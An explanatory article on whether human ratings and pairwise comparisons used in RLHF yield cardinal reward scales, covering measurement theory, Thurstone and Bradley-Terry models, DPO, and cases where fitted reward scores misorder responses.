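# Cardinal reward scales from human ratings and comparisons

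## What is a cardinal reward scale?

A cardinal reward scale assigns numbers to outcomes so that the sizes of the gaps between the numbers are meaningful, as well as their order. Suppose three chatbot answers score 2, 5 and 6. On a cardinal scale, going from the 2 to the 5 is three times as large an improvement as going from the 5 to the 6. On an ordinal scale, the same numbers show only the ranking, so 1, 2 and 3 would work just as well.

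The distinction comes from measurement theory and economics. It began to matter in practice for AI with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers turn people's judgements of a language model's answers into a numerical signal and then train the model to increase it. People mostly supply rankings, but the training procedure works with averages, which depend on the size of the gaps between scores. RLHF therefore depends on whether human judgements are precise and consistent enough to fix a scale with meaningful distances.

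In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee from its physical-science and psychology sections to consider whether anyone can measure human sensation. The members debated for seven years but made little progress, largely because they could not agree on what measurement was. Stevens (1946) responded in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* with a classification of scales that decision theorists still use.

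### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Stevens classified scales by how their numbers can be transformed without losing information. An ordinal scale allows any transformation that keeps the order. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, which gives talc a 1 and topaz an 8 because topaz scratches talc. Replacing each hardness number with 36 raised to that number would lose no information, because the minerals would stay in the same order.

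An interval scale allows only transformations of the form *x'* = *ax* + *b*, with *a* positive, which can move the zero and change the size of the unit. For example, the steps from 10 to 20 °C and from 20 to 30 °C are equal, and they remain equal in Fahrenheit, where both are 18 degrees. But 20 °C is not "twice as warm" as 10 °C, since the same two temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. A ratio scale, such as length or absolute temperature, has a zero that is not arbitrary, so it allows only multiplication by a positive constant, and "twice as much" makes sense on it.

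Economists and philosophers call an interval scale of value "cardinal", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) does. On such a scale, one improvement can be twice as large as another, because the arbitrary zero cancels when one score is subtracted from another. The zero doesn't cancel when one score is divided by another, so calling one answer twice as good as another is meaningless.

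Stevens also held that the type of scale depends on the operation used to produce the numbers. An ordinal scale requires a way to tell more from less. An interval scale also requires a way to tell when two differences are equal. For temperature, this was the expansion of a fluid, with equal volumes of expansion marking equal degrees. Narens (1981) made the related point that anyone who assumes a particular type of scale for a variable implicitly makes empirical assumptions about that variable. Calling a reward scale cardinal is therefore a claim about people that may be false, and whoever makes it should be able to name the operation that shows when two differences in reward are equal.

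The type of scale also limits which statistics are appropriate. An item at the median stays there under any order-preserving change of scale, while an item at the mean stays there only under linear ones. Stevens nevertheless saw no good reason to ban averaging ordinal data, and he acknowledged that psychologists often got fruitful results from it. He said the averages would be wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale were unequal, and a defender of RLHF could argue much the same today.

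### From a judgement to a reward

The usual route from feedback to a trained model runs as follows.

1. A developer takes a prompt, say a question about the dose of a medicine, and has a language model write two or more responses to it.
2. An annotator, a person who judges outputs to produce training data, reads the responses and records a judgement.
3. The developer uses many such judgements to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. For choices between pairs the standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which converts differences in score into probabilities of choice.
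4. The developer adjusts the language model, which in this role goes by the name of "policy", so that its responses earn high scores, and usually adds a penalty that keeps it close to its starting point.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, write the last step as choosing the policy π that maximizes the sum of π(*y*|*x*) · *r*(*x*, *y*) over all prompts *x* and responses *y*. Here π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model gives response *y* to prompt *x*, and *r* is the reward model's score. Maximizing this sum is equivalent to maximizing the policy's average score across prompts. A policy that gains 3 points on one prompt and loses 1 point on each of two others therefore scores higher overall, which is the right result only if a point is worth the same on all three prompts. Some methods, of which Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is the best known, skip the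 separate reward model and train the policy directly on the annotators' choices.

In step 2, the annotator can record one of several kinds of judgment. In a binary choice, she picks the better of two responses. In a graded choice, she also marks how much better it is. Lambert's RLHF course lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* gives two examples of graded forms. One has five points, running from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". The other, which Anthropic used for early versions of Claude, has eight points and no tie, so the annotator must favor one response. An absolute rating scores one response in isolation, such as 4 out of 5, and a thumbs-up button is the one-bit version. The rarest form is a stated price, or willingness to pay. Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators how much of a fixed budget they would spend to replace one response with another.

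Much of this detail never reaches the reward model. According to Lambert, almost everyone trains on pairwise judgements reduced to "chosen" and "rejected", and keeps ratings separately. The training data is then the same whether an annotator marks "A much better" or "A slightly better".

Putting numbers on a rating form does not make the scale cardinal either. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, classes absolute ratings as "cardinal feedback" and says they capture preference strength, but warns that annotators use the scale inconsistently. Whitfill and Slocum reject the label because a response rated 1 out of 5 is not five times less good than one rated 5 out of 5. That test is too strict, since Celsius, an interval scale, would also fail it. A better objection is that an interval scale needs equal steps, and nothing in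 a five-point form makes the step from 1 to 2 as large as the step from 4 to 5.

A price measures the size of an improvement directly, so a five-dollar improvement is five times a one-dollar improvement in dollars. To treat it as five times as valuable too, Whitfill and Slocum have to assume, as they state explicitly, that each additional dollar is worth the same to the annotator.

### Why an order is not enough

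Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, open with an AI system that must choose between a safe action with a mediocre result and a risky action that is usually good and occasionally catastrophic. Some invented numbers show the difficulty. Let the safe answer to the medicine question be worth 4. Let the risky answer be worth 6 nine times in ten and −10 otherwise. The expected value of the risky answer is

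0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × (−10) = 4.4,

so it beats the safe one. Now let the bad outcome be worth −30:

0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × (−30) = 2.4,

and the safe answer wins. The order of the three outcomes is the same in both cases. An annotator could rank them a thousand times without a single slip and the developer would still not know which answer the model should give.

The missing information is how far up the safe answer sits between the worst outcome and the best. It is 14/16 of the way up (87.5%) when the worst outcome is −10, and 34/36 (about 94.4%) when it is −30. The risky answer offers a 90% chance of the best outcome, so it is the better choice only in the first case. Changing the scale's zero or unit doesn't change these fractions. If every value in the first case is doubled and then increased by 5, the safe answer is worth 13 and the risky one 13.8, so the risky answer is still the better choice.

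The reversal can also happen when no outcome is catastrophic. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a walker faces a 60% chance of rain. If walking dry and unencumbered is worth 10, carrying an umbrella 5 and getting wet 0, she should take the umbrella, which has an expected value of 5, compared with 4 for leaving it at home. If the values are instead 8, 4 and 2, she should leave it at home, which has an expected value of 4.4, compared with 4 for taking it.

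Ordinal comparisons can mislead even when no chance is involved. Whitfill and Slocum imagine two language models and three prompts. Model A avoids a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100, and model B has slightly better style on the other two, worth 0.2 each. Model B wins two of the three comparisons but is the worse model overall. They use cases like this to prove that no algorithm with access only to ordinal comparisons can pick the most preferred model for every possible preference and every set of feasible models. This is a worst-case result. If one feasible model gave the best response on every prompt, ordinal comparisons would be enough to find it.

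Real training probably does involve trade-offs between prompts, though. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples through a run of DPO. The overall loss (the error that training tries to reduce) fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. Some of those examples may have been mislabeled, so the figure is only rough evidence of trade-offs.

### Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem

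In measuring preference, the best-known counterpart to the expanding fluid is a gamble. Frank Ramsey proposed the idea in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern built a theory on it in 1944. *Utilities*, a chapter of an open textbook, sets out the procedure. Suppose Alice prefers A to B and B to C. An experimenter offers her either B for certain or a ticket in a lottery in which 50 of the 100 tickets win A and the rest win C. If she takes B, the experimenter raises the number of tickets that win A; if she takes the lottery, the experimenter lowers it. This continues until she is indifferent. If that happens at 75 tickets, B lies three quarters of the way from C to A, which is 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 6 on a scale from 0 to 8.

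This presumes that Alice judges a lottery by its expected value on her own scale, and she might not. Von Neumann and Morgenstern replaced the presumption with conditions on her preferences among lotteries. In the modern version there are four:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, she finds at least one to be at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if she finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then she finds C at least as good as A.
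- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: if she finds B at least as good as A, she still does after each is mixed, in the same proportion, with any third prospect.

Her preferences meet all four if and only if there is a utility function *u*, an assignment of numbers to outcomes, whose expected value ranks every lottery as she does. Any other such function has the form *au* + *b* with *a* positive, so the scale is unique up to its zero and its unit, which makes it cardinal in the same sense as temperature.

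People do not reliably meet the conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the paradox that Maurice Allais published in 1953. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a 100-ticket lottery in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. The same people often prefer 33 tickets that pay $2,500 to 34 that pay $2,400. Within each choice, 66 of the tickets pay the same under both options, $2,400 in the first choice and nothing in the second. The choices are otherwise identical, so Independence requires anyone who prefers the certain $2,400 to prefer the 34 tickets too. No assignment of utilities to the sums of money fits both preferences.

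Lambert goes further and argues that essentially none of the conditions hold in RLHF, because annotators' preferences drift, depend on framing, can be cyclic when the material is complex, and have several dimensions that the reward model reduces to one. These claims appear on a lecture slide without supporting measurements. Drift also differs from the other problems, since a person could satisfy all four axioms on Monday and again on Tuesday, but with a different scale.

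The theorem derives distances from choices among lotteries, such as a choice between a mediocre response for certain and a 90% chance of an excellent one. Annotators rarely face such choices and instead compare finished responses. Complete and transitive preferences over a finite set of sure outcomes yield only an ordinal scale, so the distances in a reward model must have some other source. Kaufmann and colleagues note that, under reasonable assumptions, rankings of the comparisons themselves (is A's lead over B larger than C's lead over D?) also fix a scale up to its zero and unit.

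### Having a scale, revealing it, needing it

Whether a person has a definite scale, whether her feedback reveals it, and whether training needs it are separate questions that can have different answers.

A rater may not have a cardinal scale. Completeness requires her to rank every outcome against every other, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example where it is doubtful that she can, which is comparing two more people being able to read with two more people living to sixty. If some outcomes are incommensurable, meaning they share no common unit of value, then there are no distances between them for a questionnaire to measure. A reward model trained on her responses would still give those outcomes precise numerical scores.

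An annotator may also have a definite scale that her feedback doesn't reveal. Someone who would be indifferent between the safe answer and a lottery with 875 winning tickets in 1,000 ranks the three outcomes the same way as someone who would be indifferent at 944. Even if a developer knew both scales exactly, adding them would require a further assumption, because each has its own zero and unit.

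Some uses of a reward model depend only on the order of its scores, not on the distances between them. In best-of-*n* sampling, a system writes several responses to one prompt and returns the one with the highest score. If a developer uses the reward model only in this way, cubing every score would keep their order, and users would get the same answers. If the developer instead trains a policy to maximise average reward, cubing the scores changes the objective, and a few extreme scores can then outweigh many moderate ones.

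## How are distances inferred from choices?

RLHF estimates distances from inconsistency in annotators' choices, since annotators almost never choose among lotteries. People who compare the same two responses many times don't always pick the same one, and the closer the responses are in value, the more often the choice flips. If A beats B in 55% of comparisons and C beats D in 90%, then the gap in value between C and D is probably larger than the gap between A and B.

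### Noise as the unit

The psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), turned this idea into a way of measuring things that have no physical scale, such as the quality of handwriting or of children's drawings. He reasoned that a specimen does not look equally good on every occasion. Its apparent excellence fluctuates around a most common value, and the judge picks whichever specimen looks better at that moment. Thurstone spaced the specimens along a scale so that the fluctuations of each one form a normal distribution (a bell curve). The distance between two specimens is then

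*S*₁ − *S*₂ = *x*₁₂ · √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2*r*σ₁σ₂).

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two specimens' fluctuations, and *r* is the correlation between those fluctuations. The first specimen wins some proportion of the comparisons, and *x*₁₂ is the normal deviate of that proportion, the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a bell curve has that proportion of its area to the left. It is 0 for 50%, 1.28 for 90% and 2.33 for 99%.

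Choices alone are not enough to solve the full equation, because each pair of specimens adds an unknown *r*. Thurstone's simplest version, Case V, sets *r* to zero and makes all the σs equal. With σ as the unit, the distance becomes 1.4142 · *x*₁₂. The factor 1.4142 is the square root of 2, which appears because two specimens fluctuate in every comparison. A drawing chosen over another 90% of the time is then 1.81 units better. Thurstone thought this version good enough for rather coarse scaling.

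Distances are measured in units of the noise in a judge's choices. In *A Mental Unit of Measurement*, Thurstone proposed the standard deviation of one standard specimen's fluctuations as the natural unit for the whole scale. If a judge became twice as consistent while valuing everything as before, every measured distance would double. The choices of a judge who never wavered would give the order of the items but no finite distances between them, because no finite deviate corresponds to choosing one item 100% of the time.

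The meaning of an inferred distance also depends on where the noise in the choices comes from. In Thurstone's basic case, one person judges each pair many times. He extended it to a group in which each member judges each pair once, but he thought this safe only if prejudices for or against particular features did not split the group. RLHF usually resembles the group case. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that would justify the usual method. Under these assumptions, each annotator is perfectly consistent but has personal biases, so all the randomness comes from which annotator happens to get the task. A 90% preference for one response could then mean that one annotator in ten firmly disagrees, and reward differences would be measured in units of disagreement between annotators.

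### The Bradley-Terry model

RLHF mostly uses a close relative of Thurstone's model, which Bradley and Terry (1952), in *Rank analysis of incomplete block designs*, introduced. Before language models, researchers applied paired comparisons mainly in food technology, marketing research and sport, according to a review by Bradley, in *Paired Comparisons*. The Bradley-Terry model gives each item a positive strength *u* and makes its chance of winning equal to its share of the pair's total strength:

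P(*i* beats *j*) = *u*ᵢ / (*u*ᵢ + *u*ⱼ).

Writing *r* for the logarithm of *u* and dividing top and bottom by *u*ᵢ gives

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ)) = σ(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ),

where σ now stands for the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The odds of *i* winning are *u*ᵢ/*u*ⱼ, so the logarithm of the odds is exactly *r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ. A response that wins 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1 and leads by log 9, or 2.20.

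The Bradley-Terry model can also be derived from noise of a particular shape. Suppose each response's apparent value is its score plus an independent error, and the annotator picks whichever looks better. She picks *i* over *j* whenever the error on *j* minus the error on *i* is less than *r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ. If the errors are normal, this is Thurstone's model. If they follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) with the same spread, the difference between two errors follows a logistic distribution, which gives Bradley-Terry. With noise of scale *b*, the probability of picking *i* is σ((*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ)/*b*), so a gap of 2 with noise of scale 1 produces the same choice probabilities as a gap of 4 with noise of scale 2. Developers set *b* to 1, which, as Sun and colleagues note, absorbs the noise into the scores.

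Using the model does not require assuming Gumbel noise, though. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) collects other derivations, including one in which Bradley–Terry is the simplest model that meets certain plausible constraints.

### How training produces a distance

To train a reward model, a developer adjusts it until the annotators' actual choices are as probable as possible. For a prompt *x* with chosen response *y*₁ and rejected response *y*₂, the loss is

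−log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)).

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2. This is the cross-entropy loss that developers use to train classifiers, with the annotator's choice as the label.

Suppose 100 annotators compare A with B and 90 pick A. If *d* is A's lead, the average loss is

0.9 × (−log σ(*d*)) + 0.1 × (−log σ(−*d*)),

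which is smallest where σ(*d*) = 0.9, at *d* = 2.20. The ten dissenting labels are what stop the gap from growing. If all 100 annotators pick A, a wider gap always lowers the loss, and no finite gap is best. A real training run still ends with some number, but that number depends on when the run stopped and on what else constrained the network.

DPO relies on the same loss. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of training methods, says that DPO tends to overfit when preferences are deterministic. It also describes a remedy, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which penalises the squared distance between the gap and a target of 1. The gap for a unanimous pair is then finite, but the method's designers chose its value.

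### Does one 99% gap outweigh two 90% gaps?

A link function is the assumed curve that converts a difference in score into a probability of choice. Bradley-Terry uses the logistic curve and Thurstone uses the cumulative normal curve. The two are hard to tell apart when the options are close in score, but they diverge when one option is nearly always chosen. The table rescales both so that a score difference of 1 gives a 75% win rate, which makes their distances comparable.

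| Win rate | Logistic distance | Normal distance |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| 75% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 2.00 | 1.90 |
| 99% | 4.18 | 3.45 |
| 99.9% | 6.29 | 4.58 |

The choice of link can change what a developer should do. A change to a model might improve its answer to one prompt and worsen its answers to two others. Suppose annotators prefer the new answer 99% of the time on the first prompt and the old answer 90% of the time on each of the others. In log-odds, the gain is 4.60 and the losses add up to 4.39, so the change is worth making. In normal deviates, the gain is 2.33 and the losses add up to 2.56, so it isn't. Both links fit the three percentages perfectly, and more comparisons of the same three pairs would not favor either one. IPO's squared loss implies a third link, which gives a gap of 0.98 for a 99 to 1 split and 0.8 for a 90 to 10 split. The losses then add up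 to 1.6 and outweigh the gain.

Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, call a scale "relatively cardinal" if it is fixed, except for the choice of zero and unit, only within an assumed format of representation. Bradley-Terry scores are cardinal in that sense, with the logistic curve as the assumed format.

The curve does not have to be a pure assumption, however. Models in which choice depends on the difference in value through a single curve go by the name "Fechnerian", after the psychophysicist Gustav Fechner, and *Time will tell* (2018) traces them to a theorem that the economist Gérard Debreu published in 1958, in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility*. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, set out the theorem. They look for a utility function *u* such that *a* beats *b* at least as often as *c* beats *d* exactly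 when *u*(*a*) − *u*(*b*) is at least as large as *u*(*c*) − *u*(*d*). Debreu showed that one exists under three conditions:

- The options are rich enough to fill the gaps. If *b* beats *a* at least 80% of the time and *c* beats *a* at most 80% of the time, some option beats *a* exactly 80% of the time, and likewise for any other percentage.
- If *a* beats *b* at least as often as *c* beats *d*, then *a* beats *c* at least as often as *b* beats *d*. Davidson and Marschak call this the quadruple condition.
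- How often *x* beats *z* varies continuously with how often *x* beats *y* and how often *y* beats *z*.

The function is then unique up to its zero and unit, without anyone having to pick a curve in advance. Equal frequencies of choice show that two differences are equal, as equal expansions of a fluid did for temperature.

This suggests testing the example with three responses to one prompt, chosen so that *a* beats *b* 90% of the time and *b* beats *c* 90% of the time. The gap from *a* to *c* is then exactly two 90% gaps, whatever the curve. If *a* beats *c* less than 99% of the time, a 99% gap is larger than two 90% gaps, and if *a* wins more often, it is smaller. The logistic curve predicts that *a* beats *c* 98.8% of the time, and the normal curve predicts 99.5%. Even if both 90% figures were exact, it would take about 1,000 comparisons of *a* with *c* to put those predictions two standard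 errors apart. Thurstone had the same kind of check in mind when he wrote that only one shape of noise could produce consistent spacings, and that a rectangular distribution visibly failed. He kept the normal curve because it agreed closely with his data, but conceded he had no proof that it was the best.

Some patterns of choice fit neither the logistic nor the normal curve. The statistician Leonard Savage described one in a letter to the psychologist Duncan Luce, which Baccelli and Mongin recount. Someone wavers between *x* and *y*, slightly favoring *x*, and wavers between *z* and *x*, slightly favoring *z*, yet takes *z* over *y* without hesitation. If "slightly" means 55%, both curves predict that *z* will beat *y* only about 60% of the time. With chatbot responses, *z* could be *y* with a typo corrected, and *x* could be an answer in a quite different style. A curve that jumped from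 55% to nearly 100% when the gap doubled would fit these three responses, but it would have to fit every other pair as well. The natural explanation is that near-identical responses are easier to compare, in which case the noise varies between comparisons and no single curve can describe them all.

### How many repeats does a distance need?

Even with the right curve, lopsided comparisons measure distance badly. A proportion *p* estimated from *n* independent repeats has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). A small change in *p* changes the log-odds by 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) times as much. The standard error of the estimated log-odds is the product of the two:

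1 / √(*n* *p* (1 − *p*)).

With 100 repeats, the standard error is 0.33 at *p* = 0.9 and about 1.0 at *p* = 0.99. A distance of 4.60 therefore has a 95% interval of roughly 2.6 to 6.6, which corresponds to win rates between 93% and 99.9%. There is also a 37% chance that the weaker response loses all 100 comparisons, which makes the estimate infinite.

Even if everyone agreed on the logistic curve, 100 repeats of each comparison would not settle the question of the 99% gap. The difference between 4.60 and 4.39 is 0.20, with a standard error of 1.1. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take about 12,000 repeats of each of the three comparisons. Developers most need to measure the large gaps, but choices give the least precise estimates of them. Thurstone knew that proportions of 0.99 and 0.55 are not equally reliable, and weighted his equations accordingly.

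### One label per pair

According to Whitfill and Slocum, preference datasets typically hold a single comparison for any two responses to a prompt, and you cannot tell from one comparison how often a response would win.

Sun and colleagues describe a chatbot arena in which users had compared 130 language models in more than 1.7 million contests, an average of over 26,000 per model, which is ample for estimating 130 scores. By contrast, a reward-model dataset with *N* responses often has only *N*/2 comparisons, so each response appears once. That is too few to estimate a separate score for each response, because the required number of comparisons grows at least in proportion to *N* log *N*. The reward model also has to score responses that no annotator has seen.

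Distances can be inferred even when no pair is labeled twice, because the scores depend on features. In an early version by A. Springall, described in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Bradley Terry model*, the logarithm of an item's strength is a weighted sum of measured characteristics, and the analyst estimates the weights. A reward model replaces the weighted sum with a neural network that takes the prompt and the response as input. If answers with an obvious typo lose 99% of their comparisons across thousands of different prompts, the network can learn a gap of about 4.60 for typos, because it treats those comparisons as repeats of the same one.

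This partly answers Whitfill and Slocum's objection. Sun and colleagues prove that a network of this kind will predict choice probabilities more and more accurately as the data grow, provided that those probabilities vary smoothly with the features and training gets close enough to the lowest possible loss. But their proof assumes the Bradley-Terry model, so it doesn't cover cases where that model's curve is wrong. The inferred distances also depend on which comparisons the network pools. If it doesn't distinguish dosage errors that annotators catch every time from ones they often miss, it will give both the same intermediate gap. Kaufmann and colleagues write that without an explicit signal of preference strength, standard RLHF relies entirely on the model's generalization between comparisons to learn it.

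### The free prompt offset

One part of the reward stays undetermined however much data a developer collects, as long as every comparison is between two responses to the same prompt. Take any reward *r*(*x*, *y*) and add a number *c*(*x*) that depends only on the prompt. For two responses to that prompt,

[*r*(*x*, *y*₁) + *c*(*x*)] − [*r*(*x*, *y*₂) + *c*(*x*)] = *r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂).

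The prompt offset, a number added to the score of every answer to the same prompt, cancels when those scores are subtracted. Suppose two answers to a medical question score 5 and 3, and two poems written for another prompt score 2 and 1. Raising the medical scores to 105 and 103 while keeping the poems' scores fixed would leave the predicted choices and the loss unchanged. The trained network will still output a particular offset for each prompt, but the labels did not determine it.

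The same cancellation makes DPO possible. Raheja and Pochhi give the derivation. When a developer maximizes average reward minus a penalty of strength β for moving away from a reference policy π₀, the best policy π* satisfies

*r*(*x*, *y*) = β log(π*(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*)) + β log *Z*(*x*).

*Z*(*x*) is the constant that makes the probabilities of all responses to *x* add up to 1. Computing it would require summing over every possible response. DPO avoids this because *Z*(*x*) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared.

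An arbitrary offset does not affect which policy maximizes average reward over a fixed set of prompts. Every policy's probabilities for a prompt add up to 1, so the offset *c*(*x*) changes every policy's average reward on that prompt by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. The offset does matter when a developer compares scores across prompts, for instance to select training data, because the labels do not show that a medical answer scored 105 is better than a poem scored 2. Sun and colleagues argue for collecting comparisons between responses to different prompts, which would determine the offsets relative to one another.

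### A spelling slip and dangerous medical advice

Whitfill and Slocum's main conceptual objection to Bradley-Terry distances is that they reflect how consistently annotators choose one response over another, not how much better it is. For example, two responses to one prompt might differ only in an obvious spelling mistake, while on another prompt, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong advice. Annotators choose the better response nearly every time in both cases, so the model treats the two improvements as equally important.

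Davidson and Marschak saw the same problem in 1958. A person will always choose 6 cents over 5 cents, and a large sum over nothing. Their definition of utility would make those two differences equal, which they called "intuitively absurd". They considered exempting pairs that people choose always or never, following an old adage in psychophysics, but did not work out the mathematics. This exemption would not be enough for reward models, because if the spelling slip and the medical error each lose 99% of the time, neither is exempt and both get a gap of 4.60.

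Within a single prompt, chains of comparisons help somewhat. Suppose the accurate answer beats a misspelled copy of itself 99% of the time, and the misspelled copy beats the dangerous answer 99% of the time. The gaps add, so the misspelled copy is 4.60 below the accurate answer and the dangerous answer is 9.19 below it. But the scale's unit is still the noise in people's choices, so it measures how reliably they can tell which answer is better, not how much the difference is worth to them. Two or three easily spotted slips of style could therefore add up to as much as the medical error. This fits Baccelli and Mongin's observation that the axioms for stochastic choice never mention strength of preference, and that economists developed the theory for people who either lack a stable ordering or make mistakes in acting on one.

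The best defence of Bradley-Terry, made by Sun and colleagues, is that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, not measure the distances between them, because its job is to identify the good ones. They even propose replacing Bradley-Terry with an ordinary classifier trained only to get the order right. The argument is sound for best-of-*n* sampling but not for training that maximizes average reward, where the distances determine how many spelling mistakes count for as much as one medical error.

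## What if some comparisons are noisier than others?

Sun and colleagues' defence of Bradley-Terry holds only if the scores are in the right order. Bradley-Terry assumes that every comparison is equally noisy. Under the model, a score difference of 1 produces a 73% win rate whether the difference is a misspelled title or a false step in the middle of a long proof. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that if annotators find some differences much harder to see than others, even the order of the fitted scores can be wrong.

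### Close options and hidden differences

Xing writes the log-odds of an annotator's choice as

log-odds = η + β · Δ.

Δ is the true difference in value, which the annotator would find if she took in everything relevant. The attention multiplier β scales this difference before it affects her choices. The default η is a leaning unrelated to Δ, such as a habit of picking the response on the left. Both β and η can change from one comparison to the next. Bradley-Terry is the special case in which η is always 0 and β never changes.

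The equation comes from the economic theory of rational inattention. Suppose an annotator gains by picking the better response but loses κ units of payoff for each unit of information she takes in. Under her best strategy, the log-odds that she picks one response over the other equal a default term plus the difference in payoff divided by κ, so β is 1/κ. With a payoff difference of 2 and no default, she picks the better response 88% of the time if κ is 1, and 55% of the time if κ is 10. Xing derives this only for a fixed state of the evidence and then assumes that the equation holds for choices in general, so support for the general claim has to come from data.

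Annotators may split 50-50 because two responses are about equally good, which Xing calls "hard because close", or because one is much better in a way that they rarely notice, which is "hard because hidden". For example, they might split evenly over two summaries of a drug leaflet because both are fine, or because one gets a dose wrong in a table that few of them check. Bradley-Terry gives a reward gap of zero in either case.

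Hidden differences also distort trade-offs between prompts. Suppose a medical error lowers the true reward by 10 on a prompt with a multiplier of 0.1, and a slip of style lowers it by 2 on another prompt with a multiplier of 1. Annotators reject the error 73% of the time and the slip 88% of the time. The reward model then scores the slip as twice as bad as the error, though it is only a fifth as bad.

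### Every majority right, the ranking wrong

In Xing's main example, one prompt has three responses, A, B and C, with true values of 2, 1 and 0. There are no defaults, but the multipliers differ. The table gives multipliers, log-odds and fitted gaps in the same small unit.

| Comparison | True difference | Multiplier | Log-odds | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2/3 |
| A over C | 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 8/3 |
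| B over C | 1 | 5 | 5 | 10/3 |

The better response wins a majority in all three comparisons, yet the fitted scores are 8/3 for A, 10/3 for B and 0 for C. When choices are close to 50-50, fitting Bradley-Terry is nearly the same as fitting the log-odds by least squares. If C's score is fixed at 0, A's is *x* and B's is *y*, the fit minimizes

(*x* − *y* − 1)² + (*x* − 1)² + (*y* − 5)².

Setting the two derivatives to zero gives 2*x* − *y* = 2 and 2*y* − *x* = 4, so *x* = 8/3 and *y* = 10/3. B's large lead over C raises B's score above A's, despite A's two narrow wins. A best-of-*n* system that used these scores would return B, so the reversal also undermines Sun and colleagues' defence.

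The reversal also occurs with the exact fit, not just with the least-squares approximation. With a unit of 0.4, A beats B and C 60% of the time each, and B beats C 88% of the time. The exact fit puts B at 1.11 and A at 0.98, so it predicts that A will beat B only 47% of the time. The reversal happens only when A's wins are narrow. At a unit of about 0.63, A beats B 65% of the time and B beats C 96% of the time. Above that unit, the fit ranks A first, but the spacing is still wrong.

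The result also depends on which comparisons the developer collects. The example assumes equal numbers of all three. If the developer collected more than twice as many comparisons of A with B as of each other pair, the least-squares fit would rank A above B, even though the annotators' preferences hadn't changed. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove more generally, in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, that when no set of scores can reproduce the choice probabilities, the target of training is the closest probabilities that Bradley-Terry can represent, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives an artificial example with four responses in two groups, where the log-odds favor the first group on average but the fitted scores favor the second.

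### When can a single score exist?

Bradley-Terry requires log-odds to add up to the same total along every path between two items. In the example, the path from A through B to C gives 1 + 5 = 6, but the direct comparison of A with C gives 1. The loop from A to B to C and back to A therefore gives 1 + 5 − 1 = 5 instead of 0.

Xing proves that when comparisons connect all the items, some set of scores reproduces all the log-odds if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop. The scores are then unique up to an added constant. We can construct them by giving one item a score of 0 and scoring every other item by adding up the log-odds along any path to it from the first. All paths to an item give the same score because every loop sums to zero.

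When the condition fails, the log-odds split into a part that scores can represent and a cyclic part that they can't. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) describes a model that keeps both parts. But that would not recover the true values in Xing's example, because the part that scores can represent still gives 8/3 for A and 10/3 for B.

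Data can also meet the condition and still give the wrong distances. If annotators' preference for long answers adds a fixed bonus to the appeal of each long response, every loop still sums to zero and the bonus becomes part of the score. The distances can also be wrong if attention varies between prompts but not within them. The medical error and the slip of style would pass the test, because all comparisons within a prompt share one multiplier and no comparison links the two prompts. A dataset with one pair per prompt has no loops to test.

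### Why more labels cannot separate value from attention

The log-odds in the three-item example fit true values of 2, 1 and 0, but they fit 100, 1 and 0 equally well, with multipliers of 1/99, 1/100 and 5. Any values that put A above B and B above C will fit, because we can set each multiplier to the observed log-odds divided by the assumed difference. So without defaults, the majorities fix the order of the three responses but don't constrain the distances between them, and the scale is only ordinal.

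If defaults can vary freely too, the labels don't even determine the order of A, B and C. Values of 0, 1 and 2 would fit if the defaults were large enough to outweigh them. Xing proves both results for any finite set of comparisons. A million labels per pair would measure the log-odds almost perfectly but rule out none of these alternatives. A larger network wouldn't rule them out either. A prior over rewards would only select one of them, and the labels could never correct that choice.

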